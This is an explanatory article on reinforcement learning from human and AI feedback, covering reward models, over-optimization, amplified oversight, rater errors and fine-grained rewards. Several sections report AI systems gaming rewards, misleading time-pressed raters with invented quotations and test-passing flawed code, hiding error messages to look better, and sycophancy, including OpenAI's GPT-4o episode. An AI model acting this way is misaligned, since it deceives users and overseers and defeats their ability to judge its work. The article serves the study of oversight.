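# Combining Human and AI Feedback in Reinforcement Learning: Fine-Grained Rewards, Assisted Raters and Human-AI Disagreement

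## How human ratings become a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to score well on a reward learned from people's judgements of its outputs. Developers apply it once a model can already predict text and imitate good examples, to make its answers more helpful and less harmful. They pay human raters to judge the outputs. Raters judge badly when an output is long, technical or persuasive, and more capable models produce more outputs like these. Researchers have responded by modifying the standard procedure to split one judgement into several smaller ones and to share the judging between people and AI systems.

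In classical reinforcement learning, a designer writes a reward formula that scores behaviour, and a system learns by trial and error to raise its score. For most of what people want from a language model, nobody knows how to write that formula. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) collects cases in which hand-written rewards failed even in games. Some agents accumulated intermediate rewards without ever reaching the goal, and others quit early to avoid losing points. People can demonstrate the desired behaviour instead, but good demonstrations are hard to get, and a system that imitates them struggles to surpass the demonstrator. Comparing two finished answers is usually far less work than writing an ideal one. Two research groups independently proposed learning from such comparisons in 2011, under the name preference-based reinforcement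 learning. The name RLHF appeared about a decade later, in papers such as the one on OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022).

### The training loop

The policy is the model being trained. Given a prompt, it assigns a probability to every possible response. The developer samples two or more responses for each prompt and shows them to a rater, who says which is best. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on language models. Asked who the president of South Africa is, one model answered "Jacob Zuma", while another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a current source. The rater preferred the second answer.

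The developer uses many such choices to train a reward model, which predicts how good an output is. The reward model is typically built by replacing the output layer of a pretrained language model with one that produces a single number. A reinforcement learning algorithm, often proximal policy optimization (PPO), then uses that number to train the policy. The policy repeatedly generates responses, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring responses slightly more probable.

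People compare a limited number of responses, and the reward model learns from those comparisons to score the far larger number of responses that training produces, without a rater having to read them. In the standard loop, the reward model gives each response a single score, called a holistic reward, however many separate things the response gets right and wrong.

### From comparisons to scores

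A comparison tells the developer which response is better and nothing about by how much. The usual bridge from choices to numbers is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952. It makes the probability that a rater prefers response A to response B depend only on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1 and passes through one half when the two rewards are equal.

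Suppose the reward model gives A a reward of 2 and B a reward of 0.5. The difference of 1.5 means the predicted chance that a rater picks A is about 82%. Fitting the reward model means adjusting its rewards to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. The loss for each choice is the negative natural logarithm of its predicted probability. Here the loss is 0.20 if the rater picks A and 1.70 if the rater picks B, so a choice of B leads to a much larger adjustment. Adding 10 to both rewards would leave the prediction unchanged, because a reward is meaningful only relative to other rewards.

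The formula assumes that all raters share one set of preferences and that their choices differ only by chance. Liu and colleagues describe a common refinement that multiplies the difference by a reliability number for each rater. A rater with reliability 2 would pick A in 95% of such comparisons, and one with reliability 0.5 in only 68%. This accounts for carelessness and lack of expertise when they add random errors to a rater's choices. It doesn't correct for a rater who consistently prefers confident falsehoods to hedged truths. The reward model learns that preference, and the policy learns it from the reward model.

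### When the policy exploits the reward

The reward model's score is a proxy reward, an easily computed but imperfect substitute for the judgement that the developer wants training to satisfy. Training reinforces high-scoring responses, whether they score well because they are good or because the reward model is mistaken. Since the algorithm searches for high scores, it also tends to find the errors that inflate them.

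Developers usually penalize the policy for moving away from the model it started as. They measure the distance by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. The objective is then the average reward minus τ times the KL divergence, where τ sets the strength of the penalty. The policy that maximizes this objective gives each response a probability proportional to its probability under the starting model multiplied by $e^{r/\tau}$, where $r$ is the response's reward.

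We can use that solution to show the problem in the example above. Suppose the starting model gives A and B 49.5% of the time each, and a third response, C, 1% of the time. C is fluent but wrong and deserves a reward of 0. The reward model was trained on hardly anything like it and gives it 6. The scores of 2 for A and 0.5 for B are correct.

| Penalty strength τ | Share of responses that are C | Average proxy reward | Average true reward |
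|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1% | 1.30 | 1.24 |
| 2 | 9% | 1.93 | 1.38 |
| 1 | 47% | 3.75 | 0.91 |
| 0.5 | 98% | 5.93 | 0.03 |

With a strong penalty, training helps somewhat, because shifting weight from B to A raises the average faster than C can lower it. With a weaker penalty, the proxy reward keeps rising while the true reward collapses. This is over-optimization, or training past the point where a higher proxy reward still means better outputs. Many authors call it reward hacking.

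Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first careful measurement of the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human labels would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters and called its score the gold reward. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on such labels and optimized policies against the proxies. The gold reward rose and then fell. Under reinforcement learning it followed the curve $d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$, where d is the square root of the KL divergence and α and β are constants that depend on the reward model. Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better gold scores, though with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies learned almost nothing. In their setup, a KL penalty had the same effect as stopping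 training early and did not increase the gold reward at a given KL divergence, but they thought this might depend on the training settings.

Ordinary random error cannot account for the fall. If the proxy were the gold reward plus independent, bell-shaped noise, choosing responses with higher proxy scores would still raise the gold reward on average, though by less than the proxy score rose. If the noise varied as much as the gold reward, the gold reward would rise by half as much as the proxy score. Gao and colleagues conclude that either the noise has a less regular shape or another mechanism is at work. One possible explanation is a large error in a region that the comparisons barely covered, as with Response C.

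How far a policy can safely move depends on how much data its reward is based on. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives a rule that the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of K, the KL divergence allowed, and log M, where M is the number of comparisons. The rule closely fitted the paper's experiments, which used a 70-billion-parameter model as the rater and up to 300,000 comparisons. Because the dependence on M is logarithmic, collecting more labels does little to make further optimization safe. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, which raises the limit on gain by only about 40%.

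Removing the reward model does not prevent overoptimization either. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy directly on the comparisons, using the policy's own probabilities in place of a separate score. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the curve from Gao and colleagues also fits DPO and similar methods when GPT-4's judgments stand in for the gold reward. Correcting for length, which such training tends to exploit, did not remove the overoptimization.

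The gold-model experiments provide limited evidence about real raters. Gao and colleagues and Aouad and colleagues each used one gold model both to label the training data and to judge the final results, so the decline they measured is the reward model's failure to reproduce its rater's judgements. In real training, there is also a gap between what the rater prefers and what is actually good. More comparisons from the same raters will not close that gap, but better judgements might, which is the reason for using AI in the rating itself.

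### Feedback from people, from AI and from both

Ji, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *AI Alignment*, group the variants of the loop under the name RLxF, where x stands for whoever gives the feedback. The loop is called RLHF when people give it, and reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) when it comes from an AI rater, a model that judges outputs in place of a person. Their main example of RLAIF is Constitutional AI, a method from the company Anthropic in which a model judges responses against criteria fixed in advance. As in RLHF, the judgements train a reward model, which then trains the policy.

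Ji and colleagues apply the term "reinforcement learning from human and AI feedback" (RLHAIF) to rather different projects. In one, researchers split the task of summarizing whole books into a tree of small tasks so that people could supervise each piece. In another, a model's critiques of outputs helped people find flaws they might otherwise have missed.

*Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study by Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), offers a more useful division for what follows, between rater assistance and hybridization. Under rater assistance, an AI influences a person's judgment by giving them information, but the person still makes the decision. Under hybridization, people and AI raters work separately, and a rule combines their ratings or picks one of them for each item. A developer can use both at once.

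### Amplified oversight and complementary performance

The wider aim of these methods is amplified oversight, which means using AI to help people judge systems they could not judge well alone. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) propose that the feedback on an output should be as good as a person could give who understood all of the AI's reasons for producing it and had unlimited ability to reflect. They give the example of a legal contract of several thousand pages. Expert lawyers would need a very long time to check it, but a second AI, trained to find flaws, could point to a few lines, and a person could quickly judge whether those lines defeat the purpose of the contract. This approach assumes that a flaw is easier to assess once someone has pointed it out than it is to find. Shah and colleagues recognize that a convincing argument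 made in bad faith would undermine that assumption.

The older name, scalable oversight, is still common. Jain and colleagues prefer the newer one because "scalable" can also mean checking a very large number of ordinary outputs, which is a different problem. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) uses the two names interchangeably.

A human-AI combination achieves complementary performance when it is more accurate than either the person or the AI alone. In Jain and colleagues' fact-checking task, the AI rater was right on 87.7% of items and individual people on 75.1%. A person who reached 85% with AI assistance would have improved by almost 10 percentage points, but the developer would still have done better to use the AI alone.

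Combining human and AI ratings can improve on the AI alone only if people and the AI make different mistakes. Even always choosing the more accurate rating would help only on items where the AI is wrong and the person is right. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), such items made up 8.9% of the total, and simply combining the two sets of judgements gained 0.4 percentage points in accuracy over the AI alone.

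### Testing an oversight method

To measure how often a rater is right, researchers need answers to compare the ratings against. They use golden labels, which are high-quality answers they treat as the truth. Jain and colleagues had 1,918 of them, each for a single sentence from a response by Google's Gemini model that high-quality human raters had marked accurate or inaccurate. They chose single sentences because good labels for whole responses were harder to collect. This shows a weakness of the method, since amplified oversight is meant for cases that are hard to judge, and golden labels are harder to get for those cases. Also, if a golden label is wrong, a rater who judges the item correctly is marked wrong.

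Sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021, addresses hard cases by choosing people to suit the task. Researchers pick a task on which a model is more capable than typical people but less capable than experts. Non-experts try to get reliable answers with the model's help, and experts take no part until the end, when they check the result. Everyone may one day have to work this way with a more capable AI, but in these experiments the experts can catch the non-experts' mistakes. In Cotra's example, people with no clinical training try to get a language model to give only sound medical advice, without consulting a clinician or the medical literature.

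Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) ran a first trial in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. They used published answer keys in place of experts and let people chat with a 52-billion-parameter assistant while answering multiple-choice questions. Some questions came from MMLU, a collection of specialized exam questions. Others came from QuALITY, which asks about a story of about 5,000 words. For these, a five-minute limit kept participants from reading the whole story.

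| Average accuracy | MMLU | QuALITY (timed) |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best prompting | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Person with model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts, published estimates | 90.0% | 93.5% |

This is complementary performance on both tasks, and participants achieved it just by talking with the model. They learned to trust it on facts and distrust it on arithmetic, and some asked about each answer option separately to expose contradictions. But the evidence is thin. There were ten participants, and Bowman and colleagues dropped two of them for doing too well unaided, since sandwiching requires people who know less than the model. Participants also saw the correct answer after every question, which they could not do in real oversight. The model's help raised both their accuracy and their confidence, but it sometimes left them overconfident. When their pooled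 vote on an MMLU question reached the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right 81% of the time.

Sandwiching also depends on experts who still outperform the model. Where there are none, researchers have to simulate the gap between judge and model, either by hiding information from the judge or by using a weaker model as the judge. Shah and colleagues find drawbacks in both. Hiding a document from a person doesn't weaken their reasoning, but a future system may reason and persuade better than its judge as well as know more. A weak model may follow arguments so poorly that its verdicts are mostly noise.

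## How human raters go wrong on hard tasks

Raters can misjudge an answer because they lack the time or knowledge to check it, or because they cannot see the evidence of a mistake. Even raters who can check an answer fully may prefer one that sounds more confident, runs longer or agrees with them. Raters who judge a system's behaviour in order to train it may also overestimate what it will be able to do afterwards. Reward models often give too much weight to length and agreement with the user and too little to factual correctness, and *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*, a 2024 workshop paper, attributes this to unreliable ratings.

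Rater errors with different causes need different remedies. A longer time limit helps a hurried rater but not one who never sees the relevant log file. However, how much an error harms training depends less on its cause than on whether different raters err in the same direction.

### Random and systematic errors

Suppose one of two answers is correct, the other is wrong but confident, and careful raters would always choose the correct one. If a quarter of the labels flip at random, through slips and lapses of attention, the correct answer wins 75% of the comparisons, and the Bradley-Terry formula turns that share into a reward gap of ln(0.75/0.25), or about 1.1. The gap would be much larger without the flips, but it has the right sign, so training still favours the correct answer. Extra labels also help, since a majority of ten such raters picks the wrong answer about 2% of the time, and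 a majority of a hundred almost never does.

Suppose instead that 60% of raters prefer the confident wrong answer. The gap is now ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4, in favor of the wrong answer. With ten raters, a majority would still pick the correct answer about 17% of the time by luck. With a hundred, that chance falls below 2%, so collecting more labels only makes the developer more confident in the wrong reward.

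Training can then turn a mild preference into a strong one. Under the KL-penalized objective, training multiplies the odds of the wrong answer by $e^{0.4/\tau}$, where $\tau$ is the penalty strength. If the starting model gives the two answers equally often, the trained policy gives the wrong answer 60% of the time at $\tau = 1$, matching the raters, and 84% of the time at $\tau = 0.25$.

Random errors do harm because they fall mostly on the qualities that are hard to judge. Suppose being correct should add 3 to an answer's reward, and raters reliably favour polished prose by 1.5. If a quarter of the judgements about correctness flip at random, the learned reward for correctness drops to about 1, and the reward model will prefer a polished wrong answer to a plain correct one. The workshop paper proposes adjusting the Bradley-Terry model for how closely a rater's choice is likely to match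 their true values. In a test with raters who were likely to be unreliable, the adjusted models gave more weight to factuality than existing methods did. The adjustment requires some way of predicting when raters are unreliable.

### Raters with too little time

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether a policy trained on flawed ratings learns to fool people or only exploits the reward model in ways that any person would notice. They used two tasks with known answers. In the question-answering task, the model chose one of two answers to a question from QuALITY, the reading test that Bowman and colleagues had used, and argued for it. In the programming task, it wrote Python solutions to algorithmic puzzles from the APPS collection. A program counted as correct if it passed all of a puzzle's tests, an average of 34 per puzzle.

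Thirty-five people from the freelance site Upwork, most of them teachers, writers, editors or college students, judged the answers. They had three minutes for each, far too little to read the passage. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering, all experienced in Python, judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each and could run their own tests. Wen and colleagues had hired 45 people for the answers and 20 for the programs, but dropped those who did poorly or cheated in a practice round. They paid raters more for correct judgements and didn't tell them whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

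The training used three rewards, two for question answering and one for programming. For question answering, the general reward model was trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the outputs of two models. The task-specific one was trained on human judgments of similar answers and arguments, made without a time limit. For programming, Wen and colleagues had too few human ratings to train a reward model. They had noticed that raters wrote two or three simple tests per program, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests in the collection.

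| Before → after RLHF | Question answering, task-specific reward | Question answering, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that raters accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |
| Rise in raters' approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |

Approval rose in all three cases while correctness barely changed. On question answering, raters accepted 65% to 70% of the wrong answers, compared with about half if they had guessed at random, so after training the arguments were misleading them.

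The raters worked no less hard after RLHF than before. They used the full three minutes on questions in both cases, and on programs they spent slightly longer after RLHF (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Error rates rose for most raters, not just a few gullible ones: 71% under the task-specific reward, 76% under the general one and 90% in programming, though with only ten programmers the last result barely reached statistical significance.

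Before RLHF, the model's arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence. After RLHF, the arguments were consistent, and the quotations and statistics the model made up looked convincing. Its wrong programs also became harder to read, so raters relied on running a few tests, which the programs passed. One program passed every test its rater wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The pre-RLHF model's program for the same puzzle passed 58.3%, but it was laid out clearly enough that raters could easily find the error.

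As a control, Wen and colleagues repeated the training with a reward for true correctness and had raters judge 160 of the original 250 questions. Correctness rose, approval rose only slightly or fell, and the model misled raters far less often when it was wrong. On question answering, the model had learned to pick better answers but not to explain them, and many raters said they were unsure. On programming, raters became more confident, and their confidence matched their accuracy more closely. This suggests that the misleading outputs came from flaws in the reward rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

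The programming result is weaker evidence about learned rewards than the question-answering results, because Wen and colleagues built the programming reward to copy a known weakness of their raters. The question-answering reward models were trained on data from other people, some of them under no time pressure, and the policy still learned to fool the raters in the study. It is unknown whether it would also have fooled raters who had time to read the passage.

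Wen and colleagues also tried to detect such outputs automatically with a probe, a small classifier that takes a model's internal activity as input. The probe did little better than guessing on models trained with ordinary RLHF. A similar probe had scored 99.3%, where guessing scores 50%, at catching flawed programs from a model with a deliberately planted backdoor.

The policies were Llama 2 and DeepSeek-Coder models with 7 billion parameters, so the error rates don't describe raters who judge current systems. Newer figures come from different tasks, such as the 75.1% accuracy of individual people in Jain and colleagues' fact-checking study. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2025) re-examined cases in which a model's answer differed from a human annotator's label. The annotator was wrong in 14 of 35 such cases for OpenAI's o3-mini and 14 of 31 for GPT-4o, including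 a few in which the model was wrong too. The sample is small, and nobody checked the cases where model and annotator agreed, so these results don't give an overall error rate for either.

### Evidence the rater cannot see

An AI agent that installs software or searches the web does much of its work out of the rater's sight. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what RLHF does in this situation. In their theory, the rater sees only an observation, such as a log file, and forms a belief about what the agent did. The rater then judges the agent by the average value of the possibilities, weighted by that belief. Let $s$ be what really happened, $O(s)$ what the rater saw, $B$ the probability that the rater gives to each possibility $s'$, and $G$ its true value. Ordinary RLHF learns

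$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B(s' \mid O(s))\, G(s')$$

and so trains the policy to do what looks best to the rater.

In their main example, an agent can install a piece of software, try to install it while hiding any error messages, or leave it alone. If the log doesn't mention the software, the rater cannot tell whether the agent hid a failure or never tried. To illustrate with our own numbers, suppose half of all attempts succeed. A success is worth 4, a failure is worth -6 if the errors are visible and -8 if they are hidden, and leaving the software alone is worth 0. When the log doesn't mention the software, a trusting rater thinks there is a 10% chance that the agent hid a failure, and a suspicious rater thinks there is a 90% chance.

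| Agent's choice | True average value | Value to a trusting rater | Value to a suspicious rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave it alone | 0 | −0.8 | −7.2 |
| Try, with errors visible | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Try, with errors hidden | −2 | 1.6 | −1.6 |

The trusting rater's feedback trains the agent to hide errors, which is the worst of the three choices. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation: the policy looks better because the rater overestimates it more. The suspicious rater's feedback trains the agent to attempt the installation openly, although leaving the software alone would be better. They call this overjustification: the policy gives up some actual performance to avoid being underrated. In another of their examples, a doctoral student spends a whole weekly meeting proving that last week's work got done, which leaves no time to plan the next step.

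They prove that at least one of these failures must occur whenever RLHF with such a rater chooses a policy that is not the best, provided that the best policy doesn't also look best and that the same events always produce the same observation. How good a policy looks equals its true value, plus the average amount by which the rater overestimates it, minus the average amount by which the rater underestimates it. The policy that RLHF chooses looks better than the best policy but is worse, so the rater must overestimate it more or underestimate it less on average. DPO has the same problem.

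The theory assumes that raters are more rational than they are, which Lang and colleagues consider optimistic. It also assumes that raters don't know what policy they are judging. A perfect reasoner who did know could correct for the missing evidence and give accurate feedback without watching anything. Real raters have partial knowledge of the policy, since they learn from experience which systems take shortcuts. The experiments simulate the installation examples. They confirm that the mechanism works as described but cannot show how often it occurs in commercial training.

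### Working out what the rater believed

If raters judge what they think happened, a developer who knew their beliefs could treat each rating as feedback on the behaviour they thought they saw, rather than on what the AI actually did. In an old experiment, for example, a simulated robot hand was learning to grasp a ball, and people watching on video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball. They were wrong about the hand's position, but their approval was still good evidence that they wanted the ball grasped.

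Lang and colleagues tried this correction in four simulated cases where ordinary RLHF had failed to find the best policy. Accounting for the rater's beliefs during learning found the best policy in three of them, one by what they consider luck. It failed in the fourth because the rater could not tell two outcomes apart, a problem that can arise in other tasks too. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages, so the ratings cannot determine separate values for those two outcomes. A reward function that gives suppression a very high value would fit the ratings as well as the true one does. More comparisons would not solve this, even if the developer knew the rater's beliefs exactly.

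Nobody could write down a person's beliefs about every possible sequence of events on a computer. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) therefore describes a belief as a short list of features and how strongly the rater thinks each is present. The rater's score is the sum of these strengths, each multiplied by how much the rater values that feature.

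In one of Lang and Forré's examples, a rater judges blocks of code by four features: vulnerability to attack, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. The first block has a vulnerability that the rater misses. If the rater never notices a vulnerability in any block, the ratings contain no information about how the rater values it, and even a reward that favours vulnerable code is consistent with them. Lang and Forré then add a new block whose vulnerability the rater does notice. If the two blocks are otherwise the same, and the rater gives −3 to the new one and +1 to the first, the developer can infer that a vulnerability is worth −4 to this rater and that the first block should also have received −3.

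The correction works only if the developer knows that the second block is vulnerable and that the rater missed it, which is hard to know on tasks where people need help to judge at all. Lang and Forré loosen this requirement by showing that a richer set of features can replace an exact copy of the rater's beliefs, if a linear formula can translate it into the rater's own features and beliefs and the ratings are varied enough to leave no ambiguity. They suggest building that set from a large pretrained model, because researchers have found linear translations from such models' internal activity to concepts that people recognize. They present this as a preliminary proposal, and the work is theoretical.

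### Beliefs about what the system can do

A rater may see everything that happened and still have to guess what will happen next. For example, a rater might compare two videos of a self-driving car, one on a short road along a cliff and the other on a longer road inland. The cliff road is better for a car that drives perfectly, but the rater should prefer the inland road if training on their choice will produce a car that makes mistakes.

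In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) tested whether such beliefs affect people's choices. They showed one group a video of a simulated car driving well, another group a video of a car drifting across lanes and crashing, and a third group no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips. All the clips showed legal driving, but one in each pair was faster and left less room for error. Participants who had seen the crash chose the cautious clips more often than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015).

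The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video. Of 259 participants, 146 passed the attention checks. The analysis included 46 people from each group and counted only the answers they gave with extreme confidence. The study shows that a short video can shift ratings, but not how wrong raters' ordinary beliefs are, and it concerns cars rather than written answers.

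Dandekar and colleagues used a simulated grid with a cliff to estimate how much a rater's wrong beliefs about an agent hurt its performance. The agent moved at random a fixed share of the time, and a simulated rater made an assumption about that share. An agent that never moved at random earned 7.92 on average when the rater assumed this and 3.47 when the rater expected random moves half the time. An agent that did move at random half the time earned −7.36 when the rater knew this and −8.45 when the rater expected no random moves, because it then learned to walk too close to the cliff. But accurate beliefs were not always best, since an agent with 10% random moves earned more when the rater assumed none.

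One recommendation is to tell raters about a system's known limits or regularly show them the latest version during training. Both take little effort, but someone has to predict what the system will be able to do after training.

### A preference for agreement

Raters contribute directly to sycophancy, a trained model's tendency to affirm what a user believes at the expense of truth or good judgement. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) recounts that Sharma and colleagues analysed existing human comparisons in 2023 and found that people were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's views. This can happen even when raters have enough time and all the evidence, because a rater who knows enough to spot the error may still like being agreed with.

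*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives when training makes a model more sycophantic. This depends on the covariance, across the starting model's responses, between agreeing with the user and earning a high reward. For a small amount of training, the policy will agree more often if agreeing responses earn a higher reward on average than the others. When a share $p$ of the starting model's responses agree, the gap between the two averages is $\Delta$ and the penalty strength is $\tau$, the share rises by roughly $p(1-p)\Delta/\tau$. With half of the responses agreeing, a gap of 0.4 and a penalty strength of 1, it goes from 50% to about 60%.

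The gap arises when raters choose agreeing responses somewhat more often than their quality deserves, even if they don't consciously want flattery. In computational experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that such gaps were common and shifted behaviour in every configuration they considered. They also derive a correction that subtracts a penalty for agreement from the reward. The penalty is the smallest change that keeps sycophancy from rising above its level in the starting model. It doesn't remove existing sycophancy, and it requires a way to recognize when a response endorses the user's belief.

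In April 2025 OpenAI ran into the problem with ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

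The new model did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations before release, but none of the evaluations the company used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because users in a small trial seemed to like it. The trial relied partly on the same kind of thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback used in training, so a model that had learned to win approval could be expected to do well in it.

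This is the clearest case of the problem outside a laboratory, but it was not a controlled experiment. OpenAI changed several things at once, called its explanation an early assessment, and published no results with the new reward removed. The ratings also came from ordinary users judging their own conversations, and paid raters told to check facts might have been harder to please. Experts told Fortune (2025) at the time that sycophancy was an industry-wide problem with no easy fix, and that solving it would take substantial changes in how developers train models.

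### Persuasion by frontier models

The misleading models in the experiment by Wen and colleagues were small and had learned to persuade by accident. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, measured how well much stronger models persuade people when asked to. Participants stated how much they agreed with a position on British policy before and after discussing it by text with a person or an AI for about 14 minutes. The models included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20. The study's four experiments included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

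Members of the public moved opinions by 4.7 percentage points more than a chat about an unrelated subject did. Elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions, moved them by 8.3 points after choosing the issues and being paid to prepare for about eight hours. The AI systems moved opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Coaching the debaters with the AI that had beaten them didn't significantly improve their results. In a separate experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to give part of a £1 bonus to charity.

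When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The researchers could no longer detect any effect from the human persuaders. The immediate effect matters more for rating, because a rater gives a verdict within minutes of reading.

Speed and volume explain much of the AI's advantage. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of checkable claims it made fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did.

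Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods. An automated fact-checker estimated the share of each persuader's claims that were inaccurate, and this share barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Participants' feeling of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones.

The participants were not raters. Nobody asked them to check facts or paid them for being right, and the policy questions had no correct answer. Someone whose job is to look for errors would probably catch more of them, but would have just as much text to check. At one minute per claim, checking the 37 claims in an average AI conversation would take more than twice as long as the conversation itself.

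## Rewards for separate errors, passages and steps

A rater who compares two long answers has to find and weigh the errors in each, then report a single choice. That choice doesn't show which sentence was false or which paragraph was padding. To learn more, researchers have asked raters about one kind of error, one step of an argument or one section of a book at a time. People may answer these narrower questions more accurately, and training can then reward or penalize the words responsible.

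### Marking the errors in an answer

Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, developed Fine-Grained RLHF and tested it mainly on ambiguous factual questions, such as who was prime minister of Canada in 1920. The model received relevant Wikipedia passages with each question and answered in a paragraph.

Raters highlighted each faulty stretch of the answer and chose an error type for it. Some stretches were irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent, and others made claims that the passages contradicted or didn't support. Raters didn't fact-check the irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent stretches, so no stretch counted twice. They also judged whether the answer left out information from the passages, and wrote a corrected version.

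Two raters who marked the same 300 answers seldom agreed on exactly where an error began and ended. But they agreed 83% of the time on whether a sub-sentence (a piece of a sentence between commas or semicolons) was irrelevant, 92% of the time on whether a sentence had a factual error, and 85% of the time on whether an answer was complete. Wu and colleagues therefore gave a relevance reward for each sub-sentence, a factuality reward for each sentence and a completeness reward for each answer.

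For comparison, the same raters gave ordinary preferences between four answers to each question, comparing all six pairs. Each kind of feedback took about 6 minutes per question and cost $1.65 on average. Writing a good answer from scratch took about 15 minutes.

### Three reward models and one formula

The relevance model scores each sub-sentence +1 if it predicts no error and −1 otherwise. The factuality model does the same for each sentence, using the passages as a reference. The completeness model gives the whole answer a single score and learns from comparisons, as an ordinary reward model does. Wu and colleagues generated those comparisons automatically by sampling four answers to a question, finding the passage sentences each answer drew on, and ranking the answers by how well those sentences matched the ones behind the rater's corrected version.

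The completeness model picked the better answer in 70.9% of pairs, compared with 57.2% for a holistic model trained on the raters' preferences and 50% for guessing. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that overall quality is more ambiguous and subjective than any one aspect. Part of the gap may instead exist because an automatic rule produced the completeness comparisons, and a rule is easier to learn than people's choices. The relevance model was right on 69.6% of sub-sentences and the factuality model on 77.8% of sentences, so all three fine-grained models made many mistakes.

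A language model writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Fine-Grained RLHF gives the token at position $t$ the reward

$$r_t = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{j=1}^{L_k} \mathbb{1}(t = T_j^k)\, w_k\, R_k(x, y, j) \;-\; \beta \log \frac{P_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{P_{\text{init}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the answer, and there are $K = 3$ reward models. Model $k$ has weight $w_k$. It divides the answer into $L_k$ segments and gives segment $j$ the score $R_k(x, y, j)$. The indicator $\mathbb{1}(t = T_j^k)$ is 1 at the segment's last token and 0 elsewhere, so each score is applied at the end of its segment.

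The last term is the KL penalty, which is applied to each token. It compares the probability that the policy gives the token $a_t$ after the preceding text $s_t$ with the probability that the starting model gives it. With $\beta = 0.3$, the value used for these questions, the penalty for a token that training has made twice as likely is 0.3 × ln 2, or about 0.21.

Suppose someone asks whether water boils faster at high altitude. The model's first sentence wrongly says that it takes longer, and its second correctly says that water boils at a lower temperature there. Both are relevant. With weights of 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for factuality and 0.3 for completeness, and a completeness score of 1, the rewards before the KL penalty are:

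| Reward arrives after | Relevance | Factuality | Completeness | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence 1 (false) | +0.3 | −0.5 | | −0.2 |
| Sentence 2 (true) | +0.3 | +0.5 | +0.3 | +1.1 |

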